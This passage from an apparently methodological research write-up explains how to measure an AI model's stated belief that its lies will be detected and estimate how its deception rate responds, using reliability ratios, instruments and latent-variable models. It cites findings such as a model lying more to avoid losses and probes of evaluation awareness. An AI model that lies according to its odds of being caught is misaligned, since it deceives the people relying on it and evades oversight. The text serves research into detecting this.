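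Spreading a fixed number of calls over more wordings never increases the error, provided the wordings mean the same thing. How much it helps depends on how the error is split between wording and sampling, and the split used here is invented. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, repeated forecasts by GPT-5.4 had an average standard deviation of only 0.041, a variance of about 0.0017. If answers about detection were that steady and the wording error was still 0.0100, taking twenty samples of the same wording instead of one would raise λ only from 0.46 to 0.50.

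Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an extreme case of this in measurements of evaluation awareness, which is whether a model senses that it is being tested. Some researchers try to read this from a model's internal activity by comparing its activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël varied only the wording of those prompts and scored four Qwen2.5 models. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one pair of wordings, the reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018. Unlimited test items would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.541. These are readings of internal activity in four small models, so the figures do not carry over to stated beliefs. In Messing's test of multiple-choice accuracy, by contrast,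 wording mattered very little.

### A crossed design

Researchers can measure the split by asking about every case in every wording and every context, several times each. This is a crossed design. With 30 cases, 5 wordings, 4 contexts and 3 samples of each combination, it takes 1,800 calls. Each answer is then the sum of an overall average and these parts:

- the case's own departure from the average, which is what the researcher wants to know
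- shifts that a wording, a context or a pairing of the two causes in all cases alike
- interactions, in which a wording, a context or a pairing affects some cases differently from others
- random sampling.

With W wordings, C contexts and R samples, the error variance in a case's average is

Var(case × wording)/W + Var(case × context)/C + Var(case × wording × context)/(WC) + Var(sampling)/(WCR)

This formula omits shifts that affect all cases alike, because when every case has the same wording, the shift from that wording changes only the intercept (as long as G + L is the same throughout). If the researcher instead gave each case one wording at random, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.10 would add 0.0100 to the error variance and lower the λ of a single answer from 0.31 to 0.24.

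To estimate the parts, the researcher works from the smallest scatter to the largest and subtracts along the way. Take the running example with one context, five wordings and four samples of each:

1. The samples for the same case and wording have a variance of 0.0125 around their own average. This is the sampling variance.
2. The average of four samples still contains 0.0125/4 = 0.003125 of sampling variance. After allowing for the overall level of each case and each wording, these averages have a variance of 0.013125. Subtracting 0.003125 leaves 0.0100 for the interaction.
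3. The average for a whole case contains 0.013125/5 = 0.002625 of error. The case averages have a variance of 0.012625, so 0.0100 is left for real differences in belief, and λ is 0.0100/0.012625 = 0.79.

Skipping the last subtraction makes the measurements look more reliable than they are. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 traders reacting to each of 293 European Central Bank press conferences, and measured how much the traders' forecasts disagreed. It reports a reliability of 0.1 to 0.5 for a single run and about 0.75 for an average of ten. But it counts all the variance of the ten-run averages as real differences between conferences, and that variance still includes a tenth of the noise variance of a single run. Subtracting this would lower a reliability of 0.75 to 0.67. All ten runs also used the same prompt, so neither figure includes wording error.

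Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative result. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice of setting such estimates to zero. Messing fits all the parts at once with restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method for models of this kind. With either approach, the estimate of λ can be imprecise. In a pilot with 30 cases, uncertainty about the case averages alone would give an estimate of 0.79 a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.88.

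Separating sampling error from the highest-order interaction requires at least two samples per combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason. Asking twenty wordings once each gives the best average but does not show where the error comes from. It is still enough to estimate λ, which depends only on the total error. It is sensible to run a small pilot with repeated samples first, then use as many wordings in the main experiment as the pilot justifies.

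The analysis also has to account for how the prompts were built. Noël made 36 prompt pairs by combining six descriptions of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use. Treating them as 36 unrelated prompts gave a reliability of 0.629, while the correct analysis gave 0.257. Similarly, combining five wordings with four contexts makes twenty prompts but only five wordings. If the wording is what changes the answers, λ in the running example is 0.79, but a researcher who treated the twenty prompts as independent would report 0.90.

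### More answers or more cases

Repeating questions leaves fewer calls for new cases, which are often more useful for estimating an average score. In Messing's multiple-choice data, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a pilot-guided allocation that began by adding questions. For a payoff slope, however, adding cases narrows the interval around an estimate that is still too flat.

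Suppose a researcher has 2,100 calls and the model deceives about half the time. The researcher could run 1,050 cases with one decision and one belief answer each, which would give a fitted slope of about −0.31, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.48 to −0.14. This would clearly show that the slope is not zero, but the estimate would be a third of the real size. Alternatively, the researcher could run 100 cases with one decision and twenty differently worded belief questions each. The estimated slope would then be about −0.90, which is nearly right, but the interval would run from −1.8 to just above zero, so the experiment might not detect a slope. Repeating the decision in each of the 100 cases would narrow this interval without requiring new scenarios.

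The researcher should store the separate answers as well as their averages, since a later analysis can use one answer as an instrument for another.

### What counts as the same question

These calculations assume that all the wordings refer to the same event. In the stock-trading scenario, "Will Amy find out about the tip?" and "Will Amy suspect something?" refer to different events, so the model could reasonably give them different probabilities. The event also has to be the one that makes the model lose L. If Amy could find out and do nothing, the probability that she finds out is the wrong one to use when calculating the expected gain.

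Messing requires prompt variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. One of his five prompts for the multiple-choice test broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had kept that prompt and marked the cut-off responses wrong, wording's share of the variance would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

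Before the experiment in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), two of its authors read every paraphrase and confirmed that it kept the decision, the facts, the numbers and the relation between gains and losses. Payoff tests could use the same check. The study also compared disagreement between differently framed prompts with disagreement between repeats of the same prompt, and found that framing a choice as a gain or a loss changed the seven models' advice by more than sampling noise could explain. GPT-5 lied more to avoid a loss than to make a gain in the budget experiment, so a payoff test should compare results under the two framings instead of averaging over them.

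Answers given in different contexts can also serve as replicates, but only if the differences between the contexts should not affect the chance of detection. The name of the firm, the order of the background paragraphs or an unrelated earlier task should not affect it, but a sentence saying that an auditor reads every report should. If the model puts detection at 20% without an auditor and 60% with one, its latent beliefs differ between the two cases. Their average of 40% matches neither, and using it removes variation that the payoff test needs.

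A payoff test depends on what the tested model expects, even if that expectation is wrong, so answers from other models can't serve as replicates. They can improve a forecast, though. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many leading models make highly correlated predictions, so the best combinations include accurate models whose errors differ.

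### Temperature zero

A model can give identical answers at temperature 0 even when λ is well below 1. The wording error remains, and the sampling error becomes a fixed error that is harder to see. Suppose a model would answer 20% with probability 0.40, 30% with probability 0.35 and 40% with probability 0.25. Its answers average 28.5%, but at temperature 0 it says 20% every time. Repeating the question cannot reduce this gap of 8.5 points, and the gap's size and direction will vary from case to case.

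Messing adds that when a model reasons at length, temperature 0 can lock in early word choices that don't represent its usual range of answers. He treats temperature as a setting to choose deliberately. For a payoff test, the natural choice is the temperature used in the runs where the model decides whether to deceive.

If the researcher can see the probabilities of the possible answers and the model answers without reasoning first, a single call is enough to compute the average. This removes all the sampling error for that wording, but in the running example λ would still be 0.50.

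### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several estimates in one reply costs less than making several calls. Averaging in a second guess improves people's estimates, but, as Jhang points out, the studies that found this separated the guesses in time, whereas a model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. In one of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for a single number. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five numbers look more like a range around one judgment than five separate judgments.

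Several estimates in one reply add little information. If the sampling errors of n answers have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is the single-answer variance times [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. With a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), five estimates in one reply would raise λ in the running example from 0.31 to 0.33, while five separate samples of the same wording would raise it to 0.44. The close agreement among estimates in one reply would also make the sampling error look much smaller than it is.

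Asking for several estimates can also change the answer. Jhang tested this in a study with more than 31,000 planned responses. The main part made 45 comparisons, specified in advance, across five model configurations, covering anchoring, hindsight and other biases. Eleven showed a reliable difference in the predicted or observed direction, but only one was clearly larger than the threshold Jhang had set for an effect that matters. In that comparison, gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had occurred, and asking for five estimates increased the gap between the probability it gave and 100% by 10.7 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, asking for five estimates reduced the gap by 4.2 points.

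A follow-up with four other models separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. The problems had known answers. Some required combining a base rate with new evidence, and others described the same facts once in terms of success and once in terms of failure. The figures are percentage points, so lower is better:

| What the prompt asked for | Error in base-rate problems | Error in framing problems | Gap between success and failure framing |
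|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| A calculation, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights worsened all three measures by 2 to 4 points. Ignoring the weights when averaging the same replies changed the measures by less than 0.07 points, so the request itself caused the harm, rather than the averaging. In the framing problems, the advantage of weighted estimates over a single number also came largely from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Calculation did best, but these problems include every number the model needs, unlike most questions about detection.

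Jhang also tested questions with three possible outcomes. A payoff test may need these if, for example, a lie can go unnoticed, be noticed and forgiven, or be punished. Requiring the three probabilities to add up to 100% gave an average error of 8.67 points. Dropping the requirement and rescaling the numbers afterwards reduced the error to 7.40 points. Asking about each outcome in a separate call gave an error of 6.96 points, which was not reliably better than rescaling.

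### Repeated answers in one conversation

A researcher might also repeat the question within one conversation until the answers settle. *From Drift to Coherence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied a version of this called prompted predictive resampling. The researchers prompted a model to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, one letter per line, so each answer became part of the context for the next. They read the exact probability of every option at each step, so they could distinguish a change in the model's probabilities from random variation in the sampled answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on 50 questions from three benchmarks.

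In a detailed example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilised. The researchers largely prevented the drift by drawing five answers in separate, ordinary calls and placing them in the prompt as "seeds". They also reduced the drift with additional training that rewarded the model when its early predictions matched its later ones.

However, the stable answers were not always good ones. Llama's accuracy and calibration error show the difference:

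| Method | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 78.0% | 61.2% | 0.107 | 0.246 |
| Repeated, no seeds | 50.0% | 46.0% | 0.127 | 0.176 |
| Repeated, one seed | 74.0% | 59.2% | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| Repeated, five seeds | 78.0% | 61.2% | 0.197 | 0.128 |

Without seeds, the repeated answers were far less accurate than a single ordinary answer. The instruction to keep answering, or the model's own early answers, had evidently changed what it would otherwise have said. Five seeds restored accuracy on both tests, but calibration improved on one and got worse on the other. The paper cautions that coherence does not guarantee calibration. A researcher who waits for a model's stated chance of detection to settle may therefore get a steady number that differs from the belief behind its decision.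 Separate calls avoid this problem, and the seeds already come from separate calls.

### Mean, median or log-odds

Once the answers are in, the researcher has to combine them. Suppose a model gives the chance of detection for one case as 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 90%. With G = 90 and L = 110, the usual methods give quite different expected gains:

| Method | Combined probability | Expected gain from deceiving |
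|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 42 points |
| Median | 10% | 70 points |
| Average of the log-odds | 17% | 57 points |

The mean is the best default for combining repeated answers. The expected gain is linear in p, so the gain computed from the mean probability equals the mean of the gains computed from each answer. The results about λ above also concern means. *From Drift to Coherence* averages its repeated sequences because the mean minimises the expected squared error.

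The median makes more sense if the 90% is a blunder, for instance if the model gave the chance of *escaping* detection. But if the model really does think detection is likely in one run out of five, the median discards a belief that affects its behaviour. A decisive model with a threshold of 45% would lie in about four runs out of five, which neither the mean nor the median shows. Plotting the individual answers would show the split.

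Averaging log-odds suits errors that multiply the odds, which might turn a belief of 2% into 1% or 4% and a belief of 50% into 33% or 67%. But answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, and language models often give them. Jhang moved such answers to 0.5% and 99.5% before a log-odds analysis. The choice of limit can matter. For one answer of 0% and four of 10%, a limit of 0.5% gives a combined probability of 5.6%, and a limit of 0.1% gives 4.2%. The researcher should choose the method before looking at the deception data, because trying all three and keeping the steepest slope would bias the result in the other direction, towards too steep a slope.

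## Estimating the payoff slope from imperfect belief data

Averaging repeated answers makes the measured beliefs less noisy, but some error usually remains and keeps the fitted slope too flat. A researcher who has kept the separate answers can use the variation among them to correct the slope.

### Dividing by the reliability ratio

Random error multiplies the slope by λ, so dividing the fitted slope by λ corrects it. Statisticians call this disattenuation, and Gillen and colleagues trace it to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman. The correction requires an estimate of λ, which can come from asking the same question in two wordings. If the wordings are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the answers equals the λ of a single answer. In the running example that correlation is 0.0100/0.0325, or 0.31, and dividing the fitted slope of −0.31 by it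 gives the true slope of −1.0.

The division scales up the uncertainty along with the slope. With 1,050 cases, the interval of −0.48 to −0.14 becomes −1.54 to −0.46. An interval that includes zero before the division still includes it afterwards, so disattenuation can't make up for an experiment being too small to detect a slope.

Those figures treat λ as known exactly. If the researcher estimates λ from 100 cases that each got two wordings, its 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. Even if the fitted slope were exactly −0.31, the corrected slope could be anywhere from −0.65 to −2.6. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to between −0.85 and −1.23. To account for uncertainty in both the slope and λ, the researcher can resample the cases with replacement many times, recompute both values each time, and see how much their ratio varies.

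The estimate of λ also has to come from comparable cases. A pilot with more varied scenarios, in which latent beliefs had a standard deviation of 0.30, would give a λ of 0.80 with the same noise. Dividing −0.31 by 0.80 gives a corrected estimate of −0.38, still little more than a third of the true slope.

### One answer as an instrument for another

Researchers can skip the separate estimate of λ by asking for each belief twice and using one answer as an *instrument* for the other. An instrument is a variable that moves with the latent belief but has nothing to do with the error in the measured one. If p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the two answers and D is deception, the estimate is

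slope = Cov(D, p̂₂) / Cov(p̂₁, p̂₂)

An ordinary regression divides by the variance of a single answer, which includes the variance of its error. Here we divide by the covariance of two answers, which reflects only the latent belief they share if their errors are unrelated. In the running example, the covariance of deception and p̂₂ is −0.0100 and the covariance of the two answers is 0.0100, so the ratio is −1.0, which matches the true slope.

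It matters a great deal where the second answer comes from. Two samples of the same wording share that wording's error, which has a variance of 0.0100 in the running example. Their covariance is therefore 0.0200, and the ratio is −0.5. This is the same value that unlimited averaging of one wording would give. More generally, the estimate tends to

β × Var(p) / (Var(p) + Cov(e₁, e₂))

so any error that the two answers share continues to flatten the slope.

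The usual diagnostic for instruments doesn't detect this problem because it checks for *weak* instruments, which are barely correlated with the variable they stand in for. Two samples of the same wording give the wrong slope, but they look like the stronger instrument because their correlation is 0.62, compared with only 0.31 for answers to different wordings.

Espinal Maya (2026) faced this problem in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18,796 work tasks for how much generative AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 rescored about a fifth of them. Using the Sonnet scores as an instrument for the Haiku scores raised the estimated relation between an occupation's score and wages from 0.080 to 0.100. Espinal Maya takes this increase as evidence that the scores contain classical measurement error and that the method corrects it.

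But the two Claude models agreed with each other far more than with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On 114 tasks that all three models scored, the correlation was 0.77 between Haiku and Sonnet, 0.41 between Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and 0.31 between Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. It is at least as plausible that they make worse ones, since models with similar training may make similar mistakes, and shared mistakes would leave the slope too flat. The correction also moved a second coefficient from 0.048 to 0.041, further from the paper's independent estimate of 0.234.

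(In that study, the models were measuring a property of occupations, so a second model was a reasonable source of a second score. In a payoff test, both answers have to come from the model whose deception is under study.)

Instruments that really are weak also make the slope estimate unreliable. If latent beliefs in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.10, the covariance of answers to two wordings would be 0.0025. With 100 cases, the estimated covariance would be negative about one time in six, and the estimated slope would then probably have the wrong sign. If the estimated covariance were positive but close to zero, the estimated slope would be very large. A researcher who gets such estimates needs scenarios that differ more in how likely detection seems.

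### Combining both orderings

With two answers per case, the researcher can use either one as an instrument for the other. Neither choice is better in principle, but the two can give different estimates in a limited sample. For one pair of risk measures, Gillen and colleagues got a correlation of 0.59 with one ordering and 0.50 with the other.

Their solution, which they call Obviously Related Instrumental Variables (ORIV), uses both. Each case enters the dataset twice. In one copy p̂₁ is the measured belief and p̂₂ is the instrument, and in the other they swap places. A single regression then estimates one slope from both copies. With two answers per case, this slope is the average of the two separate estimates. The researcher also has to cluster the standard errors by case, which tells the software that the two copies belong together. Otherwise it treats 700 cases as 1,400 and reports too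 narrow an interval.

The gain in precision is worth having. Suppose the researcher has 2,100 calls to spend on the running example, where each case needs one decision and at least one belief answer:

| Use of 2,100 calls | Expected estimate | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 cases, one answer each, no correction | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.14 |
| The same, divided by a λ that is already known | −1.00 | −1.54 to −0.46 |
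| 700 cases, two wordings, one ordering | −1.00 | −1.68 to −0.32 |
| 700 cases, two wordings, both orderings | −1.00 | −1.56 to −0.44 |
| 700 cases, one wording sampled twice, both orderings | −0.50 | −0.80 to −0.20 |

Using both orderings with two wordings is almost as precise as dividing by a known λ, and doesn't require knowing λ. It also works better than using the same 2,100 calls on 100 cases with twenty wordings each, which gave an interval from −1.8 to just above zero. Three wordings in 525 cases would work about as well as two in 700. The last row is the most likely to mislead, because its interval is fairly narrow but excludes the true slope.

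Gillen and colleagues used the method to repeat an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy on two kinds of aversion. Many people dislike betting on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Many also dislike compound lotteries, in which a random draw with known odds first decides the mixture. Halevy found a correlation of around 0.5 between the two aversions and concluded that they were related but distinct. Gillen and colleagues had 786 students at the California Institute of Technology value each kind of bet twice, once with 20 balls and once with 30. They then subtracted what the students would pay for a bet with a known half-and-half mixture.

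The correction raised the correlation between the two aversions from 0.44 to 0.85, with a 90% interval of 0.71 to 0.995. Subtracting the same noisy value from both measures could have made them look more alike. However, the correction also raised the correlation between the values of the two bets before subtraction, from 0.65 to 0.85.

Even a very high corrected correlation doesn't show that two things are the same. *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion* describes an experiment in which researchers taught one group how to work out the overall odds of a compound lottery. Aversion to compound lotteries almost disappeared in that group, while aversion to ambiguity barely changed. The usual strong correlation between the two remained only among untrained people. Likewise, a corrected payoff slope describes how closely deception follows belief in the cases the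 researcher used, and something else about those cases might drive both.

### Separate runs, shared reasoning and personas

Instruments also recover the true slope when a model's belief varies from run to run, provided the researcher collects both answers in the same way. Both can come from runs that are separate from the decision, or both can branch off from the same reasoning as the decision, as long as asking doesn't disturb the choice.

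ORIV gives the wrong slope when one answer follows the decision's reasoning and the other doesn't. In the earlier example, average beliefs have a variance of 0.0100 across cases and the sampled reasoning adds 0.0050. Using the separate answer as the instrument gives −1.0. Using the answer that shares the decision's reasoning gives −1.5, because that answer also picks up the part of the belief specific to the acting run. ORIV averages the two estimates, giving −1.25.

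Using the second belief answer as an instrument for the first also removes the spurious seven-point persona effect in the running example. If the regression includes the persona cue, the cue's estimated direct effect is zero on average. When payoffs also vary, the researcher computes the expected gain separately from each answer and uses one gain as an instrument for the other.

All of this assumes that the two errors are unrelated to each other, the latent belief and the decision. If the model compresses its probabilities in the same way under every wording, the instrument removes the noise but not this distortion, so a scale compressed by half gives an estimated slope of −2.0.

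### When a second answer isn't available

Sometimes researchers can't get usable replicates. In *Assessing Consumer Demand with Noisy Neural Measurements*, Webb, Mehta and Levy (2019) wanted to use activity in the parts of the brain that respond to value to predict what people would buy. Participants lay in a scanner and looked at 20 items, such as films, books and lotteries, and later chose between every possible pair. The scans were extremely noisy, with an earlier estimate putting the standard deviation of their error at more than four times that of the randomness in people's choices. The researchers report that neither averaging nor instruments were feasible with these data.

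They instead added two measurements that should be unrelated to value, one from the visual cortex and one from part of the insula. Noise in a scan tends to affect several regions at once. If the visual cortex reading is unusually high, the reading from a value region is probably too high as well, and the regression can adjust for that. Adding these measurements roughly doubled the estimated effect of brain activity on choice and improved predictions of new choices.

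A payoff test could try something similar by asking, in the same run, for the probability of an event unrelated to the deception, such as rain on the day of the meeting. If something in the context makes the model give high numbers in general, it should raise both answers. No one appears to have tried this with deception, and it would fail if the unrelated answer also reflected how cautious or closely watched the model thought it was. Controlling for that answer in the regression would then remove some of the real differences in belief along with the noise.

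### Why a sudden change in behaviour is harder to correct

Disattenuation works for a straight line but falls short for a probit curve, and it does worst for the most decisive models. For the probit slopes in the running example, again per standard deviation of latent belief, dividing by the λ of 0.31 gives:

| True slope | Fitted slope | Fitted slope divided by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
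| 1 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| Infinite | 0.37 | 1.20 |

A perfectly decisive model would come out as only slightly more responsive than one with a true slope of 1.

If beliefs and errors are normal, an exact correction exists. With f for the size of the fitted slope, the size of the true slope is

f / √(λ² − f²(1 − λ))

This recovers every value in the first column, but near the top of the range, a small change in the fitted slope changes the estimate enormously. A fitted slope of 0.34 implies a true slope of about 3, while 0.37 implies an infinite one, and values above 0.37 have no solution. With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval for a perfectly decisive model's fitted slope would be roughly 0.32 to 0.42. The researcher could then rule out true slopes below about 2 but could not tell how far above 2 the true slope is.

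*Simulation-extrapolation* does not require a formula. The researcher first estimates the size of the measurement error, for instance from a crossed design. They then add increasing amounts of random error to the stated beliefs, refitting the choice model many times at each noise level and averaging the slopes. This shows how the slope shrinks as the noise grows. They fit a curve to these averages and extend it back to zero total measurement error.

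In the straight-line version of the running example, the slope is −0.31 with the original error, −0.18 when the error variance doubles and −0.13 when it triples. Extrapolating the exact curve through these points to zero error gives the true slope, −1.0. In a more complicated model, the researcher doesn't know the exact curve and often uses a quadratic. Here, a quadratic fitted to five noise levels between the original variance and three times that gives −0.50, which is a substantial improvement on −0.31 but still only half the true slope. The method works better when the noise is mild, because the extrapolation is shorter. A quadratic always gives a finite estimate, so it can't recover the infinite slope of a decisive model.

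(The noise check by Yamin and colleagues resembles the first half of this procedure. Without the extrapolation, it shows how much additional noise would matter, but not how much the original noise already did.)

Whatever the shape of the response, the instrument formula estimates the slope of the straight line that best fits deception against latent belief, as long as the errors are unrelated. For a decisive model whose threshold lies at the average belief, with the spread of the running example, that slope is about −4.0, so a ten-point rise in the believed chance of detection goes with a 40-point fall in lying. An ordinary regression on one answer would give −1.2. The estimate is useful as an average over the cases in the experiment, but we can't tell from it whether behaviour changes gradually or all at once. It also depends on how much beliefs vary across those cases. If they had half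 the spread, the same model would have a slope of −8.0.

### Modelling beliefs and choices together

To learn the shape of the response, researchers can build the measurement error into the choice model. Smolin and Wilder do this by giving every case i a latent belief zᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, which affects everything the language model says or chooses about that case:

stated probability ~ Beta(zᵢφ, (1 − zᵢ)φ)

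log-odds of acting in decision j = cⱼ + sⱼ × logit(zᵢ)

The beta distribution is a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With these settings its mean is zᵢ, so stated probabilities scatter around the latent belief, and a higher precision φ means less scatter. With φ = 10, stated probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.15 when the latent belief is 40%, as in the running example, but only 0.07 when it is 5%. This is more realistic than error of constant size, which would produce some answers below 0% or above 100% when the latent belief is near those limits.

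In the second line, logit(z) is the log-odds of the latent belief. The language model is equally likely to act or not when logit(zᵢ) equals −cⱼ/sⱼ, so each decision has its own threshold. The positive number sⱼ determines how sharply the choice responds to the belief. A rising belief makes the language model only slightly more likely to act when sⱼ is small, but flips the choice almost as soon as it crosses the threshold when sⱼ is very large. A related formula covers answers on five-point scales.

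Smolin and Wilder also estimate the distribution of latent beliefs across cases, using a flexible curve with seven adjustable points. They assume that the outputs for a case are independent of one another once zᵢ is fixed, so any dependence between them must come from zᵢ.

The estimates use 16 outputs for each of 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments), or 24,000 responses per language model. As in the branching experiment, three of the outputs were probability judgments, one of them numerical, and 13 were decisions. In the kidney domain, for example, the model had to decide whether to screen the patient, once without further guidance and once under each of twelve instructions about thresholds, costs or bets.

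Smolin and Wilder use about 64% of the cases to find the values of φ, cⱼ, sⱼ and the belief distribution that make the observed outputs most probable, and another 16% to decide when to stop fitting. Since they don't know zᵢ, they average over all its possible values. They then hold these estimates fixed. For each of the remaining 20% of cases, they infer which beliefs are plausible given some of the outputs and use them to predict the others, such as the decisions from the probability judgments.

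The main measure of success is concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Random guessing would give 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variance in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions.

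For the best models, a single stated probability recovers over 90% of this performance, counting only concordance above 0.5. If the full set of outputs reached 0.90, that one number would reach at least 0.86. This is encouraging for payoff tests, which often have little other data to use. However, none of the three domains involves the model's own deception. In Werewolf, players lie to one another, but the model only judged, from the viewpoint of a player who was not a werewolf, whether another player was one. It remains to be tested whether a single stated probability is as informative about the chance of being caught in a lie.

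### Applying the latent-variable model to deception

Smolin and Wilder also fit a version in which different instructions share the same coefficients and the formula subtracts the threshold that each instruction implies. A payoff test could use it with little change. If z is the believed chance of detection, and p\* = G/(G + L) is the point of indifference, then

log-odds of lying = c − s × [logit(z) − logit(p\*)]

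If s is zero, the model's belief about detection doesn't affect how often it lies. If c is well above zero, the model tends to lie even when it has nothing to gain on average. With the payoffs Xu and colleagues used, p\* is 45%. If c is zero and the model believes detection is 35% likely, it would lie 60% of the time with s = 1 and 89% of the time with s = 5.

This approach deals with noise and curvature together, but it needs more than one belief answer per case. Noisy reports can make a decisive model look hesitant, so a researcher with only one stated probability and one decision per case can't distinguish a decisive model from a hesitant one unless they already know how noisy the reports are. Formulas like the ones above would still produce an estimate, but it would depend on the assumed shapes of the curves. The researcher could get the missing information by asking the belief question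 in a second wording, asking for a rating on a five-point scale, or offering the model a bet on whether the lie will come out.

The independence assumption fails if a phrase shared by several belief questions raises all their answers in some cases, and the fitted z will then include that error. Two samples from one wording have the same problem, but it is harder to notice here.

If a researcher infers z from the deception decisions, showing that z predicts those same decisions shows very little. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by leaving the outputs they want to predict out of the inference for each test case. A payoff test should likewise predict deception decisions from beliefs inferred without using those decisions.

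### Beliefs that come as a distribution

The estimators so far mostly treat the belief about a case as one number. A researcher may instead have a distribution, which can arise in two very different ways. A model may express uncertainty within a single run, for instance by giving two equally likely values for the chance of detection, 10% or 70%, depending on whether an auditor reads the report. Or it may give 10% in half of its runs and 70% in the other half. Both distributions have a mean of 40%.

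With G = 90 and L = 110, the expected gain from deceiving is 90 − 200p. In the single uncertain run, the two possibilities are worth 70 and −50 points, which average to 10. Because the formula is linear in p, this equals the gain at the mean probability of 40%. A model that maximises expected gain would therefore lie every time, and the researcher can predict this from the mean without using the full distribution.

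If the belief differs between runs, a decisive model lies in the runs where it expects to gain 70 points and stays honest in those where it expects to lose 50. It lies half the time. No single run holds a belief of 40%, so the researcher has to work out the probability of lying for each belief and then average those probabilities:

rate of lying = average over runs of Pr(lie given pᵣ)

How much the order of these steps matters depends on how sharply the model responds to the expected gain V:

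| Response to expected gain | Rate of lying at the mean belief | Average rate over the two beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle (log-odds of lying = 0.01V) | 52% | 52% |
| Moderate (log-odds of lying = 0.05V) | 62% | 52% |
| Decisive (lies whenever V is positive) | 100% | 50% |

Using the mean belief is good enough when the model's response is gentle, because the response is then close to a straight line over this range, but it is badly wrong for a decisive model. A researcher who entered the mean belief of 40% into a choice model and saw lies in only half the runs would wrongly conclude that the language model chose at random.

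Some of the spread in the model's answers is reporting error, which has no effect on its choices, so the distribution of answers is not quite the right one to average over. In the earlier example, a decisive model lies in 92% of runs because its beliefs average 35%, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and its threshold is 45%. If reporting error doubles the variance, in line with the even split in the branching experiment, the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who treated all of that spread as variation in belief would predict lies in only 84% of runs. The latent-variable model could account for this by letting z vary between runs as well as between cases, but the researcher would need several answers from each piece of reasoning to separate variation in belief from reporting error.

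Uncertainty within a run can still matter if the model can act on it. Suppose the model that is unsure whether the probability is 10% or 70% can check, without losing points, whether an auditor reads the report. It would then lie only when there was no auditor, and its expected gain would rise from 10 points to 35. Its mean belief before checking is still 40%, but it now has a reason to investigate first, which a researcher who recorded only the mean would miss.

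The mean can also mislead when the model is unsure about the penalty as well as the risk. If there is no auditor, detection might be 10% likely and carry a penalty of 10 points, and if there is one, it might be 70% likely and carry a penalty of 210. The averages are still 40% and 110 points, which give lying an expected gain of 10 points. But lying is worth 80 points in the first situation and −120 in the second, so its expected value is −20, and a model that stays honest here is following its payoffs. The researcher therefore has to ask about the risk and the penalty together for each situation, and then average the gains.

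## Checking that stated beliefs are the ones the model acts on

Correcting for random error recovers how deception responds to whatever a model's answers have in common, but that common part may not be the belief the model acts on. A model could give the same estimate of the chance of detection however the question is worded, so that λ is 1, but base its choices on a different estimate that it never states. The corrected payoff slope could then be zero even though the model responds strongly to payoffs.

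Stated beliefs are *reliable* if they repeat, *calibrated* if the events a model calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and *action-guiding* if its choices follow them. Each property can hold without the other two. Take three invented models, for all of which lying pays only if the chance of detection is below 45%:

- One model always says 90% about a case where lies come to light 20% of the time, and always says 60% about a case where they come to light 70% of the time. It lies equally often in both. Its answers are reliable and nothing else.
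- Another model faces cases with or without an auditor and with or without a suspicious manager, all four combinations being equally common. Lies come to light 10% of the time with neither, 50% with one and 90% with both. In each run the model notices only one of the two clues, and says 70% if it is present and 30% if it is absent. These answers match the frequencies exactly, but in a case with an auditor and a trusting manager they swing between 70% and 30%. The model lies half the time whatever it says.
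- A last model says 20% in some runs and 60% in others about a case where lies come to light 70% of the time. It lies whenever it has said 20% and never when it has said 60%. Its answers are neither reliable nor calibrated, but they guide its actions.

Replicates test only reliability, so the other two properties need checks of their own.

### Items with a known chance of detection

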